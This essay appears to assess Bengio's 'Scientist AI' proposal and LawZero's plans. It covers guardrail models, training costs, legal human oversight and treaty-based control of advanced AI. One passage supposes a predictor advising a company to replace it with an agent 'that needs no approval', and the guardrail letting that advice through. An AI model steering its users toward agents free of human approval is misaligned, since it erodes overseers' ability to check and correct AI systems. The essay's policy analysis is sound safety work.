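Even if the design works, it will do little good if everyone uses something else. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that actively seeking information is the best way to do science, so a system that can't explore will always lag behind systems from laboratories that allow exploration. Bengio answers, in the interview with 80,000 Hours, that Scientist AI can learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next. It can also calculate which experiment would reduce its uncertainty most, and a guarded agent could run it. This answers most of the objection, but records of other agents contain little information about situations that none of them has been in.

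Bengio even expects Scientist AI to be more capable than current models of the same size, because its training rewards coherent explanations that still hold when circumstances change. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted this, since companies would presumably invest in the approach if it worked better. Bengio replied that companies were too busy competing with one another to consider a different approach, and that he hadn't yet published the mathematics. Either of them could be right, and only training such a system can settle the question.

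LawZero plans to train models with fewer than about 10 billion adjustable numbers from scratch, and compare them with ordinary models of the same size and training data. In a second experiment, it gives existing models extra training to make them more honest, but a lower score on standard tests afterward wouldn't show that honesty reduces ability. Most of the openly available models it has tried score worse on those tests after a little extra training of any kind, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to the tests.

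Time and money are more serious obstacles. The guarantees apply only to a system trained from scratch, and Bengio says an agent able to compete would need about as much computing power as the leading models. LawZero can't pay for that itself. Training an existing model further is much cheaper, but the guarantees then no longer apply. Bengio expects a small guardrail fairly soon, while the full agent "might take more years than months". A guardrail as capable as the agent it checks would roughly double the cost of training, though he thinks it could be smaller because it only has to forecast harm.

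Wiblin also explained why many safety researchers prefer to improve current models. If simple fixes could reduce the chance of disaster from 50% to 10%, they would lower the risk four times as much as a perfect method that removed the last 10%. Bengio replied that researchers should do both. That seems right, because nobody knows whether the simple fixes will bring the risk close to 10%. But doing both means that Scientist AI has to compete for people and computing power with work that companies can use immediately.

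The last criticism is that the predictor may itself recommend agents, a point *Tools want to become agents* makes about tools in general. A company could ask which change would raise its profits most, and the correct answer might be to replace the predictor with an agent that needs no approval. The guardrail would withhold this advice if it forecast enough additional harm. But if rivals were already building such agents, one more might add little to the forecast harm, and the guardrail would allow the answer.

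### Limits on access and on owners

A provider that keeps a predictor on its own computers can check who its customers are, look for related questions across accounts and cut off people who misuse it. These measures would help against the ten people who pool their answers. They stop working once somebody steals or publishes the predictor, because anyone with enough computing power can then run it without them.

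Laws can apply to owners as well as users. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard that every legal regime it covers relies on, including the European Union's AI Act. It says oversight is real only if reviewers know they may override the system, practise on cases where it is known to be wrong, see how confident it is, and can reject its advice without risking their careers. If a law only required someone to click "approve", the hospital would have a person to blame, but patients would get little protection.

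No national law can restrain a government that uses the predictor against its own people or its neighbours. Bengio proposes a treaty in which countries promise to develop advanced AI safely, share the benefits, and not use it to dominate others. He wants a coalition to make the main decisions, so that no single government can seize control. Wiblin objects that ten or twenty governments could join forces to oppress everyone else. Countries that distrust each other would also need ways to verify each other's compliance, and Bengio says there isn't yet enough research on how to do that.
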